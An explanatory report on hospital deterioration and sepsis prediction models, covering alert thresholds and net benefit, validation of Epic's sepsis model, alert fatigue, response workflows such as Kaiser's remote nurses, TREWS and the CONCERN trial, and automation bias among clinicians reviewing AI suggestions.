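A hospital with no alerts has a net benefit of zero. If a model's net benefit is below zero, the hospital would do better without that model's alerts.

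In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 50 will deteriorate. The hospital can set a higher threshold, with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity, or a lower one, with 80% for both. The table assumes that each patient triggers at most one alert and that a nurse spends 15 minutes on each. It gives net benefit per 1,000 patients.

| | Higher threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 30 | 40 |
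| Missed cases | 20 | 10 |
| False alerts | 95 | 190 |
| Positive predictive value | 24% | 17% |
| Nurse time | 31 hours | 58 hours |
| Net benefit if a missed case is 19 times as bad as a false alarm | 25 | 30 |
| Net benefit if it is 9 times as bad | 19.4 | 18.9 |
| Net benefit if it is 4 times as bad | 6.3 | −7.5 |

At a specificity of 90%, 95 of the 950 patients who stay well will still trigger an alert. False alerts therefore outnumber true ones by about three to one, even at the higher threshold.

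Lowering the threshold finds ten more patients and produces 105 more alerts, which take about 26 hours of nursing time. Each of the first 30 patients takes roughly an hour to find, while each of the extra ten takes more than two and a half. If the 1,000 patients pass through the hospital in a week, the alerts occupy one full-time nurse for most of the week at the higher threshold and about one and a half nurses at the lower one.

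The lower threshold adds ten true alerts and 95 false ones, so it is better only if a missed case is more than 9.5 times as bad as a false alarm. If a missed case is only four times as bad, the lower threshold is worse than having no alerts. Two hospitals with the same model and similar patients could reasonably choose different thresholds if they respond to alerts differently, because repeating a set of observations takes far fewer resources than calling the emergency team.

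### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that can make organs fail, and early treatment reduces deaths. Many American hospitals screen for it with a model from Epic Systems, a company that sells electronic health records. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the first version on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

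*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested that version on past records from the University of Michigan's hospital. The records covered 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients between December 2018 and October 2019, and sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays. The model's AUC was 0.63, far below what Epic had reported. At a threshold score of 6, the model flagged 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. For every 1,000 hospital stays, that is roughly 190 patients with an alert, 23 sepsis cases found and 47 missed.

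Part of the disagreement with Epic was about how to define sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepts that Epic's own analysis was not wrong, but he considers the billing codes Epic used to define sepsis too imprecise to identify when it starts.

The first version also used antibiotics as an input. Doctors prescribe antibiotics when they already suspect an infection, so a model can appear accurate by detecting their suspicion. Dutta and colleagues cite an evaluation in which the model's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than chance, when researchers counted only scores from before treatment began. Other hospitals had better results, and *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* gives a range of 0.47 to 0.83 across studies.

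All of these results concern the first version of Epic's model. In 2022 Epic released a second version, which each health system can adjust to its own past patients. By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the second version, although more than 100 organisations still used the first.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) evaluated the second version in live use at four health systems, over 227,091 emergency visits and hospital stays. To compare the sites fairly, the researchers found the threshold that gave 60% sensitivity at each one.

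| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits and stays with sepsis | 4.1% | 6.4% | 3.5% | 1.8% |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold score for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value, counted once per visit or stay | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per sepsis case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

The new version was better than the old one at every site and on every measure. At the same sensitivity, only 7% to 14% of the patients whom the old version flagged had sepsis. The new version also gave useful warning before doctors acted. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers compared it with the first order for antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture, and its warnings typically came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before that order.

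MetroHealth had a higher AUC than Oregon, but Oregon had a higher positive predictive value, meaning that a larger share of its flagged patients had sepsis, because sepsis was more than three times as common there. The right threshold also varied widely. Michigan needed a threshold of 14 to flag 60% of its sepsis cases, so it would have flagged fewer if it had copied Emory's threshold of 37.

The last row of the table is closer to what staff would experience if the software repeated its alerts. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, so one patient can exceed the threshold many times. A hospital that acted on every score above the threshold would handle 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis that starts within 12 hours. If the period is the whole stay, the figure falls to between four and eight. The longer period suits decisions such as adding a patient to a watch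 list, but a doctor deciding whether to give antibiotics tonight needs the shorter one.

The 60% sensitivity also somewhat overstates the share of sepsis cases the model flags. The model's scores are unreliable in the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour. These patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If the model flags 60% of the remaining 70%, it flags about 42% of the total.

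### Alert fatigue and limited staff

After many false alerts, staff respond more slowly or stop responding, a problem known as alert fatigue. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* gives the example of a patient whose breathing rate is always high. The NHS score NEWS2 keeps triggering alerts for him although nothing has changed. The repeated checks also interrupt his sleep and can make him think he is getting worse.

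Alert fatigue complicates the threshold rule, which treats C_FP, the cost of a false alert, as fixed. If each false alert makes a nurse slightly less likely to answer the next true one, C_FP rises with the number of alerts she has already had, and a hospital that counts only the 15 minutes spent on each false alert will set its threshold too low.

The NHS team that developed the survival model set its thresholds at 50 for an amber alert and 80 for a red one to reduce the number of alerts. A threshold of 20 performed about as well as a NEWS2 score of 7, the level that calls for an emergency response. In the team's test data, 60% of red alerts were correct, compared with 16% of alerts at a NEWS2 score of 7 or more. These are the developers' own results from past records at one hospital, so the figures may differ elsewhere.

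Better models can reduce the burden of alerts without a higher threshold. *MultiCardioNet* (Jandoubi and Akhloufi, 2026) cites a review of six studies in which staff using statistical models had to assess 4.9 patients to find one who was deteriorating, compared with 7.1 for staff using traditional points systems. Hospitals can also silence repeat alerts. Wong and colleagues simulated blocking further alerts from the new Epic model for eight hours after the first alert about a patient. This greatly reduced the number of alerts, but most of the remaining alerts were still false.

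Even staff who never tire of alerts have limited hours. In the worked example, suppose the nurses can answer only 125 alerts. At the higher threshold, they answer all of them and find 30 deteriorating patients. The lower threshold produces 230 alerts, and if the nurses answer 125 of them in no particular order, they will find only about 22 deteriorating patients, even though this setting is more sensitive. They could avoid this by answering the highest scores first, but that has the same effect as raising the threshold.

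Some hospitals set the threshold by capacity instead of comparing costs. The care-management programme's 97th-percentile threshold, for example, identified a fixed share of patients however ill they were. The capacity to act on alerts also matters. At a conference panel reported by Becker's Health IT (2026), Michael Pfeffer of Stanford Health Care argued against scanning every patient for a disease if the hospital has no appointments for those it finds. Sri Adusumalli of Penn Medicine doubted that human review could remain the main safeguard, partly because "there are not enough humans".

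### Testing the model silently first

A hospital can learn most of these numbers before any nurse receives an alert, by running the model silently on its current patients and later comparing the scores with what happened to them.

Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States, tested the second Epic model before deciding whether to use it. Dutta and colleagues trained the model on about 250,000 of the health system's past encounters, then ran it silently from March to August 2024 over 198,494 emergency visits and hospital stays. They checked it against three standard definitions of sepsis, one from clinical research, one from federal quality reporting and one from public health surveillance. Among the same patients, there were 5,832 cases of sepsis under the research definition (AUC 0.89), 2,366 under the quality definition (AUC 0.94) and 3,881 under the surveillance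 definition (AUC 0.85). A hospital that tests a model against only one definition may therefore misjudge how well it works.

The test also showed the effects of different alert thresholds. Under the research definition, a threshold of 9 gave the best balance between sensitivity and specificity. It flagged 82% of sepsis cases but also 21% of all visits and stays, and only 11% of those flagged involved sepsis. Among patients admitted through the emergency department, the best balance was at 18, which still flagged more than a third of them. Positive predictive value did not exceed 50% at any threshold. The model had a positive net benefit only at low break-even probabilities, where a false alarm does little harm. On these figures, an alert could justify a quick check by a nurse but would be a poor reason by itself to start antibiotics.

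A model is harder to test fairly once its alerts are live. The research definition counts a patient as having a suspected infection only if a clinician orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert can prompt a doctor to do both, and the patient may then count as a sepsis case that the model correctly predicted. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this could have inflated their results, although sepsis rates did not rise after the change to the new model, which suggests that the effect was small. Successful early treatment can cause the opposite error by making a correct alert look false. A silent test avoids both problems, but Wong and colleagues could not run one because the four health systems already relied on sepsis alerts.

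A silent test can still miss a poorly chosen target if it checks the model's predictions only against that target. Impact Pro would have passed a comparison of predicted and actual costs. To find the problem, a hospital would have had to compare the health of Black and White patients with the same score. This may not take much data. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a method its developers tested on the choice between cost and illness as targets. They report that a sample of 1,024 patients, half Black and half White, was enough to identify the less biased target.

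Silent testing is harder for small hospitals. Mass General Brigham's two critical access hospitals (a category for small, mostly rural hospitals) had only 102 sepsis cases between them in more than five months. A hospital that size would have to test for much longer or pool its results with other hospitals before it could choose a threshold with any confidence.

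## What happens after the alert in hospital early-warning systems

An accurate alert helps a patient only if someone responds to it usefully. Churpek, Carey and colleagues (2025), in *Multicenter Development and Prospective Validation of eCARTv5*, tested a deterioration model on nearly two million admissions to 21 hospitals. The model ranked patients better than older scores did, with an AUC of 0.83, and the results supported its clearance by the US Food and Drug Administration. The study measured how well the scores predicted deterioration, not whether patients did better when staff acted on them.

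An alert about deterioration also does not show which treatment the patient needs. *Treatment Recommendations for Clinical Deterioration on the Wards* (Pulick, Carey and colleagues, 2026) describes how reviewers read the records of 3,995 hospital stays in which a patient's early-warning score had reached the top 5%. The patient had deteriorated in 2,480 of these stays. The rest were false alarms, such as a pulse that rose because the patient had got out of bed. The reviewers judged that 231 of the 622 deteriorating patients at one health system needed a rapid infusion of fluid and 93 needed diuretics, which remove fluid from the body. Someone therefore has to assess the patient before treatment starts, and hospitals differ in whom they alert first and what that person may do.

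### Remote nurses at Kaiser Permanente

Kaiser Permanente, an American health insurer and hospital group, runs the Advance Alert Monitor in its 21 hospitals in northern California. Every hour, software estimates each ward patient's risk of dying on the ward or needing an unplanned transfer to intensive care within 12 hours. The alert threshold is a risk of 8%. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) reports that at this threshold the model catches 49% of deteriorating patients and produces about one new alert a day for every 35 patients.

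If the woman on the surgical ward crosses that threshold, the alert goes to a specially trained nurse who works remotely, and nothing appears on her own nurse's screen. The remote nurse reads the woman's record and calls a rapid-response nurse at the hospital. The two nurses review the case together, as Paulson, Dummett and colleagues (2020) describe in *What Do We Do After the Pilot Is Done*. The rapid-response nurse, who has no regular patients, then carries out a structured assessment and contacts the doctor. The doctor can start a rescue protocol, which may include a move to intensive care, or request an urgent palliative care consultation, or do both. Afterwards the remote nurse follows the woman's record to check that the hospital team meets the programme's standards.

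In an earlier pilot at two hospitals, clinicians saw the scores on their own dashboards. Kaiser removed them before expanding the programme, to protect ward staff from alert fatigue. The remote nurses handle about 16,000 alerts a year, or roughly two per hospital per day.

The remote nurse is in the loop because the rapid-response team isn't called about the alert until she calls them. According to Kaiser Permanente's *Real-time alerts associated with lower mortality* (2020), she decides from the record whether anyone needs to intervene on site. She has the time and authority to stop a false alert, but because she cannot see the patient, she could also stop a correct one.

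Escobar and colleagues evaluated the programme as it spread to 19 hospitals between August 2016 and February 2019. They compared 15,487 hospital stays in which a patient crossed the alert threshold while the programme was running with 28,462 in which a patient crossed it before the programme had started. Within 30 days of the real or hypothetical alert, 15.8% of the first group and 20.4% of the second had died. After adjustment for illness, age and other differences, the relative risk of death was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.78 to 0.90). The researchers estimated that the programme avoided 3.0 deaths per 1,000 eligible patients (confidence interval 1.2 to 4.8).

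Patients below the threshold had a relative risk of death of 0.97 (0.93 to 1.02), so there was no sign in their mortality that extra attention for flagged patients had taken staff away from them.

The rollout was not a randomised trial. Kaiser chose the order of the first three hospitals at random, but the order of the other 16 depended on geography and on when implementation teams were available. The researchers adjusted for the general trend in mortality over time, but they could not rule out that a broader change in hospital culture caused the drop. They also found no clinically significant changes in vital-sign checks or treatments that might explain it. Flagged patients were less likely to die without a palliative care referral, which may matter a great deal to a patient but does not explain why fewer died.

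### Sepsis alerts that clinicians confirm or dismiss

Duke University Hospital's Sepsis Watch also puts a nurse between the model and the doctor. Rapid-response nurses watch the model's output on a dashboard and phone an emergency doctor about patients at high risk of sepsis. The doctor then decides whether to treat.

At Johns Hopkins, the Targeted Real-time Early Warning System (TREWS) prompts the treating clinicians themselves to respond to its alerts. A clinician who opens an alert records either that she suspects an infection or that she does not believe there is a new or worsening one. Her answer leaves a record of whether she agreed with the alert or overrode it. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* describes the system that TREWS replaced at one 285-bed hospital, a pop-up that appeared whenever a patient met fixed criteria.

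The main evaluation of TREWS, published in 2022, covered five hospitals and included 6,877 patients who turned out to have sepsis and who received antibiotics within 24 hours after an alert, but not before it. Clinicians confirmed 61% of the alerts within three hours. *Systems Bioengineering of Septic Shock Metabolism* reports that adjusted mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower (95% confidence interval 1.7 to 5.1) among patients whose alerts were confirmed within that time, a relative reduction of 18.7% (9.4% to 27.0%).

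This was a cohort study, although *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a trial. Nobody assigned alerts to prompt or slow responses, and clinicians may have had reasons for answering some of them late. For example, a patient whose alert went unanswered for more than three hours may have had a small or overwhelmed care team, according to Freethink's *A sepsis-catching AI has proven effective in hospitals*.

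Comparing patients by how quickly staff answered their alerts can mislead, as this invented example shows. Suppose that answering an alert promptly makes no difference. On quiet shifts, 1,000 patients trigger alerts, 10% of them die, and staff answer 80% of the alerts promptly. On busy shifts, 1,000 patients trigger alerts, 20% die because all their care is slower, and staff answer only 40% promptly. Of the 1,200 patients whose alerts were answered promptly, 160 die, or 13.3%. Of the other 800, 140 die, or 17.5%. Mortality therefore appears to be 24% lower after a prompt answer, a larger reduction than in the TREWS study.

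Differences between patients can have a similar effect. Someone with a high fever and an infected wound is easy to diagnose, so a doctor will probably confirm the alert quickly, but would probably have started treatment quickly without it. A confused patient with no fever is harder to diagnose, so the alert may go unanswered and treatment may start late. The bias can also run the other way. If doctors respond fastest to the patients closest to death, prompt responses will look less useful than they are.

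The TREWS researchers adjusted for many such differences, but could adjust only for what the hospitals had recorded. Hospitals record a patient's blood pressure much more reliably than the number of emergencies the patient's nurse was handling.

The comparison group also included every patient whose alert was not confirmed in the first three hours, so it mixed two kinds of failure. Some clinicians may not have looked at the alert, while others may have looked and wrongly dismissed it. A hospital could reduce the first kind of failure with more staff or a clearer display, but the second is an error of judgement. Since everyone in the main comparison had sepsis, the result does not show how often clinicians correctly dismissed false alerts.

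Kaiser's evaluation counted every patient who crossed the alert threshold after the programme started, whether or not anyone responded. It therefore avoids the problem of comparing answered alerts with unanswered ones, and a busy team's late responses count against the programme.

### The CONCERN trial

The largest randomised trial described here tested Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs (CONCERN), a model that uses registered nurses' behaviour as evidence. A nurse may notice that a patient on a surgical ward is slightly paler and slower to answer than before, while the patient's vital signs are still normal. The nurse then checks on the patient more often than hospital policy requires and adds comments to the record. According to *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain*, other staff rarely look at such comments. CONCERN detects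 changes in what the nurse records, when and how often, and uses them to estimate the patient's risk over the next 24 hours, without needing information about what worried the nurse.

The score appears as a green, yellow or red icon next to the patient's name in the electronic record and is updated every hour. Every nurse, doctor and other prescriber on the patient's team can see the icon and double-click it to see what the score is based on. The icon does not interrupt anyone, and nobody has to respond to it. Each person keeps the authority they had before. The main change is that a doctor can see signs of a nurse's concern without a phone call.

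*Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System* (Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues, 2024) reported the results as a preprint, and *Nature Medicine* published the final paper in April 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 74 units in four hospitals, half to display the icon and half to continue usual care. The trial ran for a year at each of two health systems in the north-eastern United States, between October 2020 and October 2022, and the analysis covered 60,893 hospital stays.

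At any given moment, patients on units with the icon had about a 36% lower risk of dying in hospital (adjusted hazard ratio 0.644, 95% confidence interval 0.532 to 0.778). Their risk of sepsis was about 7.5% lower (hazard ratio 0.925, 0.861 to 0.993), but their risk of an unplanned transfer to intensive care was about 25% higher (hazard ratio 1.249, 1.093 to 1.426). Rossetti and colleagues interpret the extra transfers as earlier rescue, which fits the lower mortality, though the trial did not test that explanation separately. Cardiac arrests and readmissions did not differ significantly.

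Patients on units with the icon also had shorter stays. The preprint reports a reduction of 11.2%, but its adjusted ratio of 0.914 (0.902 to 0.926) corresponds to about 9%.

A 36% reduction in deaths is very large for a coloured icon, and several details of the trial are reasons for caution. The analysis followed each patient only to the first serious event, so if a patient had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and died there a week later, the trial counted only the transfer. Units with the icon had more transfers, so this could make the icon look better, but it probably does not explain the whole result. At usual care's crude rates, the icon units would have recorded about 58 fewer transfers and 133 more deaths. Even if all 58 extra transfers had ended in death, they would account for less than half of the difference in deaths.

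The trial also left out patients who received a do-not-resuscitate order before any of the events it counted. If a red icon prompted a doctor to discuss such an order with a dying patient, that patient's death would no longer count. This would bias the results in the icon's favour, though the effect could be small.

By chance, the usual-care group also had more intensive care units than the icon group (12 versus nine), and intensive care patients are more likely to die. The hazard ratio adjusts for this, but the raw death rates do not. NEJM Journal Watch reports those rates as 0.55% with the icon and 0.95% without, a difference of one death for every 250 patients, but the true benefit per patient may well be smaller.

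Even with these problems, CONCERN is better evidence that showing staff a score can reduce deaths than the Kaiser or TREWS study, because the researchers assigned the units at random. A replication elsewhere would be useful, especially in hospitals where nurses chart differently.

### How much the nurses' charting adds

A hospital that already has patients' vital signs might wonder whether it also needs data on nurses' behaviour. In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) compared the two in 63,285 intensive care patients, of whom 5.4% died or had a cardiac arrest. They made one prediction per patient, 12 hours before death, cardiac arrest or discharge.

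| Information used | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs and consciousness, in a standard points score | 24% | 12% | 0.67 |
| How often nurses recorded observations | 23% | 19% | 0.67 |
| Both | 28% | 26% | 0.71 |

The number of times nurses recorded information predicted death or cardiac arrest about as well as a score based on the vital-sign readings. Combining the two worked better than either alone, so nurses' behaviour contains information that the vital signs do not. Part of the gain over the score may have come about because the researchers fitted the combined model to their data but left the score's points fixed. Even the combined model missed 72% of the patients who died or had a cardiac arrest.

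The patients were in intensive care, and the data lacked the time of day, which CONCERN uses. The comparison therefore supports the idea behind CONCERN more than it tests the product.

Using nurses' behaviour as an input gives them some influence over the score, but it also makes the score depend on their working conditions. If a ward is so short of staff that a worried nurse has no time for extra checks, her patient's icon could stay green. The trial found a benefit even during the pandemic's staff shortages, but a hospital that changes its charting rules or automates its observations would need to check the model again.

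### Alerts sent straight to doctors and response teams

Other randomised trials have had mixed results. *A randomized trial of real‐time automated clinical deterioration alerts* (Kollef and colleagues, 2014) studied 571 patients on eight medical units at Barnes-Jewish Hospital in St Louis. The software sent alerts about some patients directly to the rapid-response team and hid alerts about the others. Almost the same proportion of patients moved to intensive care with alerts (17.8%) as without (18.2%). Escobar and colleagues report that hospital mortality did not differ either, though patients in the alert group went home sooner. A trial of this size could easily miss a modest reduction in deaths.

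A much larger trial found fewer deaths. *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality* reports on 39 doctors and 15,965 patients. A model estimated each patient's risk of death from an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity, and doctors in the intervention group received a report and warning messages about those at high risk. Within 90 days, 3.6% of the intervention group died, compared with 4.3% of the control group. The hazard ratio was 0.83 (95% confidence interval 0.70 to 0.99), so the data are compatible with anything from a large benefit to almost none.

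*Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis Recognition and Intervention* found that only three of 11 studies had measured what happened to treatment or patients after deployment. In one of the three, a cluster-randomised trial in a Thai emergency department, 68% of sepsis patients received antibiotics within an hour of arrival when alerts were used, compared with about 60% without them. Faster antibiotics could plausibly reduce deaths, but these figures measure a change in care rather than in patient outcomes.

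Alerts can also fail because staff ignore them. Escobar and colleagues cite a hospital study of an automated version of the National Early Warning Score, NEWS2's predecessor, that found no change in deaths or intensive care admissions. The number of alerts frustrated clinicians, and ward nurses largely ignored the score.

### Separating the model, the attention and the protocol

A fall in patient deaths after a hospital introduces alerts has three possible causes. The model may have identified patients staff would otherwise have missed. Staff may have paid more attention to sick patients, in which case a cruder score might have worked as well. Or the hospital may have improved its response, for example by adding rapid-response nurses with no other patients. A hospital deciding what to buy needs to know which of these reduced deaths, because only the first depends on having a better model.

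There is some evidence that the response itself reduces mortality. *Reduction in hospital-wide mortality after implementation of a rapid response team* describes a hospital where mortality fell from 15.5 to 13.7 deaths per 1,000 discharges after it introduced a response team. However, Escobar and colleagues cite a study of 292 Australian hospitals in which mortality was already falling before the hospitals introduced response teams and continued to fall afterwards.

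The studies differ in how much of this they can separate:

| Study | Randomised | What the comparison group did not have | Effect on deaths (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advance Alert Monitor | No | Alerts, remote nurses and the new response protocol | Relative risk 0.84 (0.78 to 0.90) |
| TREWS | No | Confirmation within three hours (both groups had alerts) | 18.7% lower (9.4% to 27.0%) |
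| CONCERN | Yes, by unit | The coloured icon | Hazard ratio 0.64 (0.53 to 0.78) |
| Electrocardiogram alerts | Yes | The AI report and warnings | Hazard ratio 0.83 (0.70 to 0.99) |
| Kollef and colleagues | Yes | Alerts to the response team | No change |
| Response team introduced | No | The response team | Relative risk 0.89 (0.82 to 0.96) |

Kaiser introduced every part of the programme at once, so the 16% reduction can be attributed only to the programme as a whole. Escobar and colleagues say they cannot determine the exact causes, and they leave the relative contributions of the model and the rescue and palliative care procedures to later research. A hospital that bought the model without hiring the nurses would have no good reason to expect the same result.

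Both groups in the TREWS study had the model, so the study compares clinicians' responses and cannot show how many patients would have died without any alerts. *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* contrasts TREWS with the Epic Sepsis Model and gives much of the credit for TREWS's success to the nurses and doctors who helped to design it. This is a reasonable guess, because the two systems also differ in training data, prediction target and institutional support, as the article acknowledges.

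CONCERN comes closest to isolating the effect of the score, because the hospitals kept the same escalation policies on all units, so a new formal protocol cannot explain the difference. But the trial does not separate the effect of the information in the icon from the effect of the attention it attracts. A doctor who sees a red icon may visit the patient an hour earlier, and she might have done the same if a much simpler score had turned it red. Wan and colleagues, two of whom also worked on CONCERN, name training, implementation and the visual display as other possible reasons for its success.

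Attention alone could plausibly help patients. The protocol for a trial in heart patients, *Predictive Monitoring–Impact in Acute Care Cardiology Trial (PM-IMPACCT)*, says that simply paying greater attention to patients who may be deteriorating can lead to earlier action. To test this, researchers could give one group of wards the full model's alerts and another group the same number of alerts from a simple score, with the same staffing and instructions in both. If patients did equally well in both groups, the full model would have added little beyond the simple score.

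When a randomised trial is impossible, two other designs are stronger than a plain before-and-after comparison. The first adds wards that never receive the alerts. Verma and colleagues used it in 2024 to study CHARTWatch, a deterioration alert system in Toronto. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes how they compared 13,649 general medicine admissions, some before and some after the alerts began, with 8,470 admissions to specialist medical units that had no alerts. If deaths fall equally in both places, something other than the alerts is probably responsible. This design accounts for hospital-wide trends, but not for a change that affects only the general medicine wards. It also cannot separate the three causes, since CHARTWatch came with a care pathway for high-risk patients, and nurses used its risk information to decide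 whom to monitor and how to divide patients among themselves.

The second design, regression discontinuity, compares patients just above and just below the alert threshold. Suppose a hospital sends an alert at a score of 60. Patients who score 59 and 61 are almost equally ill, but only those who score 61 trigger an alert, so a sudden difference in their outcomes is probably due to the alert and the response to it. *Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Intervention for Detecting Clinical Deterioration* used this design and found that the intervention significantly reduced the risk of an escalation in care. The design provides little evidence about patients far above the threshold, who are the most ill and whom staff might have noticed anyway. It also can't separate the effect of the alert from the effect of the response.

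### Human screening compared with automatic escalation

None of these studies tested whether a person should screen alerts before they reach the response team. To find out, a hospital group would have to randomly assign some hospitals to have a nurse review each alert and others to have software page the team directly, with the same model, threshold and response team at every hospital. Kaiser's comparison hospitals had no alerts, so its results cannot show what the remote nurses added. Kollef and colleagues sent alerts directly to the team but did not compare this with nurse screening.

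A few studies have compared automatic calls with the older practice of waiting for ward staff to notice a problem and call for help. Subbe, Duller and Bellomo (2017), in *Effect of an automated notification system for deteriorating ward patients*, studied two ward areas in a British hospital before and after monitors began to relay abnormal vital signs to the response team. Notifications rose from 405 to 524, and deaths fell from 173 among 2,139 patients to 147 among 2,263. Balshi, Al-Odat and colleagues (2022), in *Tele-Rapid Response Team (Tele-RRT)*, made a similar comparison in Saudi Arabia. Resuscitations fell from 3.8 per 1,000 inpatient days, when ward nurses calculated scores by hand and called the team, to 2.3 after a wireless network began to send the scores automatically. Na, Ko and colleagues (2021), in *Automated alert and activation of medical emergency team using early warning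 score*, also set out to compare automated activation with phone calls.

These results suggest that a hospital should not rely on a busy ward nurse to detect every problem and make every call. They are not evidence against having a remote nurse review alerts produced by software. Subbe's and Balshi's studies were unrandomised before-and-after comparisons, and the monitoring equipment changed at the same time as the route of the call.

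Without a direct test of nurse screening, a hospital can still work out what it would need to know to judge it. Suppose that 20 out of 100 alerts are correct, and that a screening nurse stops 40 of the 80 false alerts and one of the correct ones. The response team makes 40 fewer unnecessary visits, and one deteriorating patient gets no visit. Ignoring the nurse's own time, screening is worth it only if missing that patient is less than 40 times as bad as an unnecessary visit. Screening is harder to justify if it also delays help for the other 19 patients. The answer could differ between hospitals. Kaiser spreads the cost of its remote nurses over 21 hospitals, which Escobar and colleagues note may not be feasible elsewhere. A small hospital with two alerts a day might manage well if software paged the response team directly.

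## How well clinicians catch a model's errors

Suppose a model produces 1,000 outputs, 100 of them wrong, and a doctor reviews them all. She corrects 40 of the errors but also overturns 45 of the 900 correct outputs. Her review has made the results slightly less accurate, with 895 correct outputs instead of 900, though her colleagues may well remember the 40 errors she caught.

In general, let e be the share of outputs that are wrong, c the share of those errors that the reviewer corrects, and w the share of correct outputs that she overturns. Review improves accuracy only if

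e × c > (1 − e) × w

For this doctor, the left side is 10% × 40%, or 4%, and the right side is 90% × 5%, or 4.5%. A more accurate model makes the condition harder to meet, because it leaves fewer errors to correct and more correct outputs to overturn. The table shows how many correct outputs a reviewer who corrects 40% of the errors can overturn before accuracy falls.

| Outputs that are wrong | Correct outputs she can afford to overturn |
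|---|---|
| 30% | 17% |
| 10% | 4.4% |
| 2% | 0.8% |

A reviewer who improved the results of an old model could therefore make a new one's results worse, without having become any less skilled.

When some errors matter more than others, they need to be weighted as well as counted. Suppose the outputs are alerts and decisions not to alert, and the hospital considers a missed case nine times as bad as a false alarm. The doctor's 40 corrections consist of 10 missed cases and 30 false alarms, so they are worth 10 × 9 + 30, or 120 false alarms. Her 45 mistakes are either true alerts she dismissed or false alarms she raised. Although accuracy has fallen, she does more good than harm unless ten or more of the 45 are dismissed true alerts, in which case she does more harm.

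A hospital needs more than a count of overrides to measure how well clinicians catch a model's errors. It needs to know the clinician's own first decision, the model's output and the final decision, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends. It also needs to find out later what was wrong with the patient, so that it can count how many correct decisions became incorrect and how many incorrect ones became correct. Few hospitals routinely collect all of this information, so most of the evidence comes from experiments in which researchers already knew the right answers.

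### Following wrong advice

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists believed that an AI system was suggesting a rating for each mammogram. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. The researchers made 12 of the next 40 suggestions wrong.

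The first two columns below come from the experiment, and the other two come from applying the override arithmetic to the 28 correct and 12 incorrect suggestions.

| Radiologists | Ratings correct when the AI was right | Ratings correct when the AI was wrong | Errors corrected, of 12 | Correct suggestions overturned, of 28 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 | 5.2 |
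| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 | 5.0 |

On these figures, the very experienced radiologists were about as accurate as the suggestions alone, and the other two groups less so. Experience helped radiologists resist wrong suggestions but made almost no difference to how often they accepted correct ones.

The experiment probably overstates the problem, though. Diagnostic Imaging notes that the researchers did not compare these results with those of radiologists reading without AI. Some of the 12 mammograms may have been hard to rate with or without it.

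AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a pilot study in which Yan Chen's team at the University of Nottingham had ten readers interpret 60 mammography cases without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI product. The AI had missed the cancer in 14 of the cases. For those, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. Eye tracking showed that they also looked at these images slightly less carefully when using the AI, with fewer and shorter fixations.

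When the AI marks nothing, readers have no bad advice to reject, so this half of automation bias is easier to overlook. The readers did much better with false alarms. When the AI marked something harmless, they correctly cleared 39% of patients with the AI's help, compared with 21% without it. The product displays a score with each mark, and low scores may have reassured them. The sample was small, and the researchers had chosen far more AI errors than a screening clinic would see, so the study shows how readers respond to errors but not how often errors would occur.

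Findings vary on whether experience protects clinicians from a model's errors. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* tested nine readers on brain scans, some of which came with false AI findings. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such scans as unremarkable without AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable with or without AI. However, even the most experienced readers in the mammography experiment were often wrong when the AI was, so a hospital cannot rely on seniority for protection.

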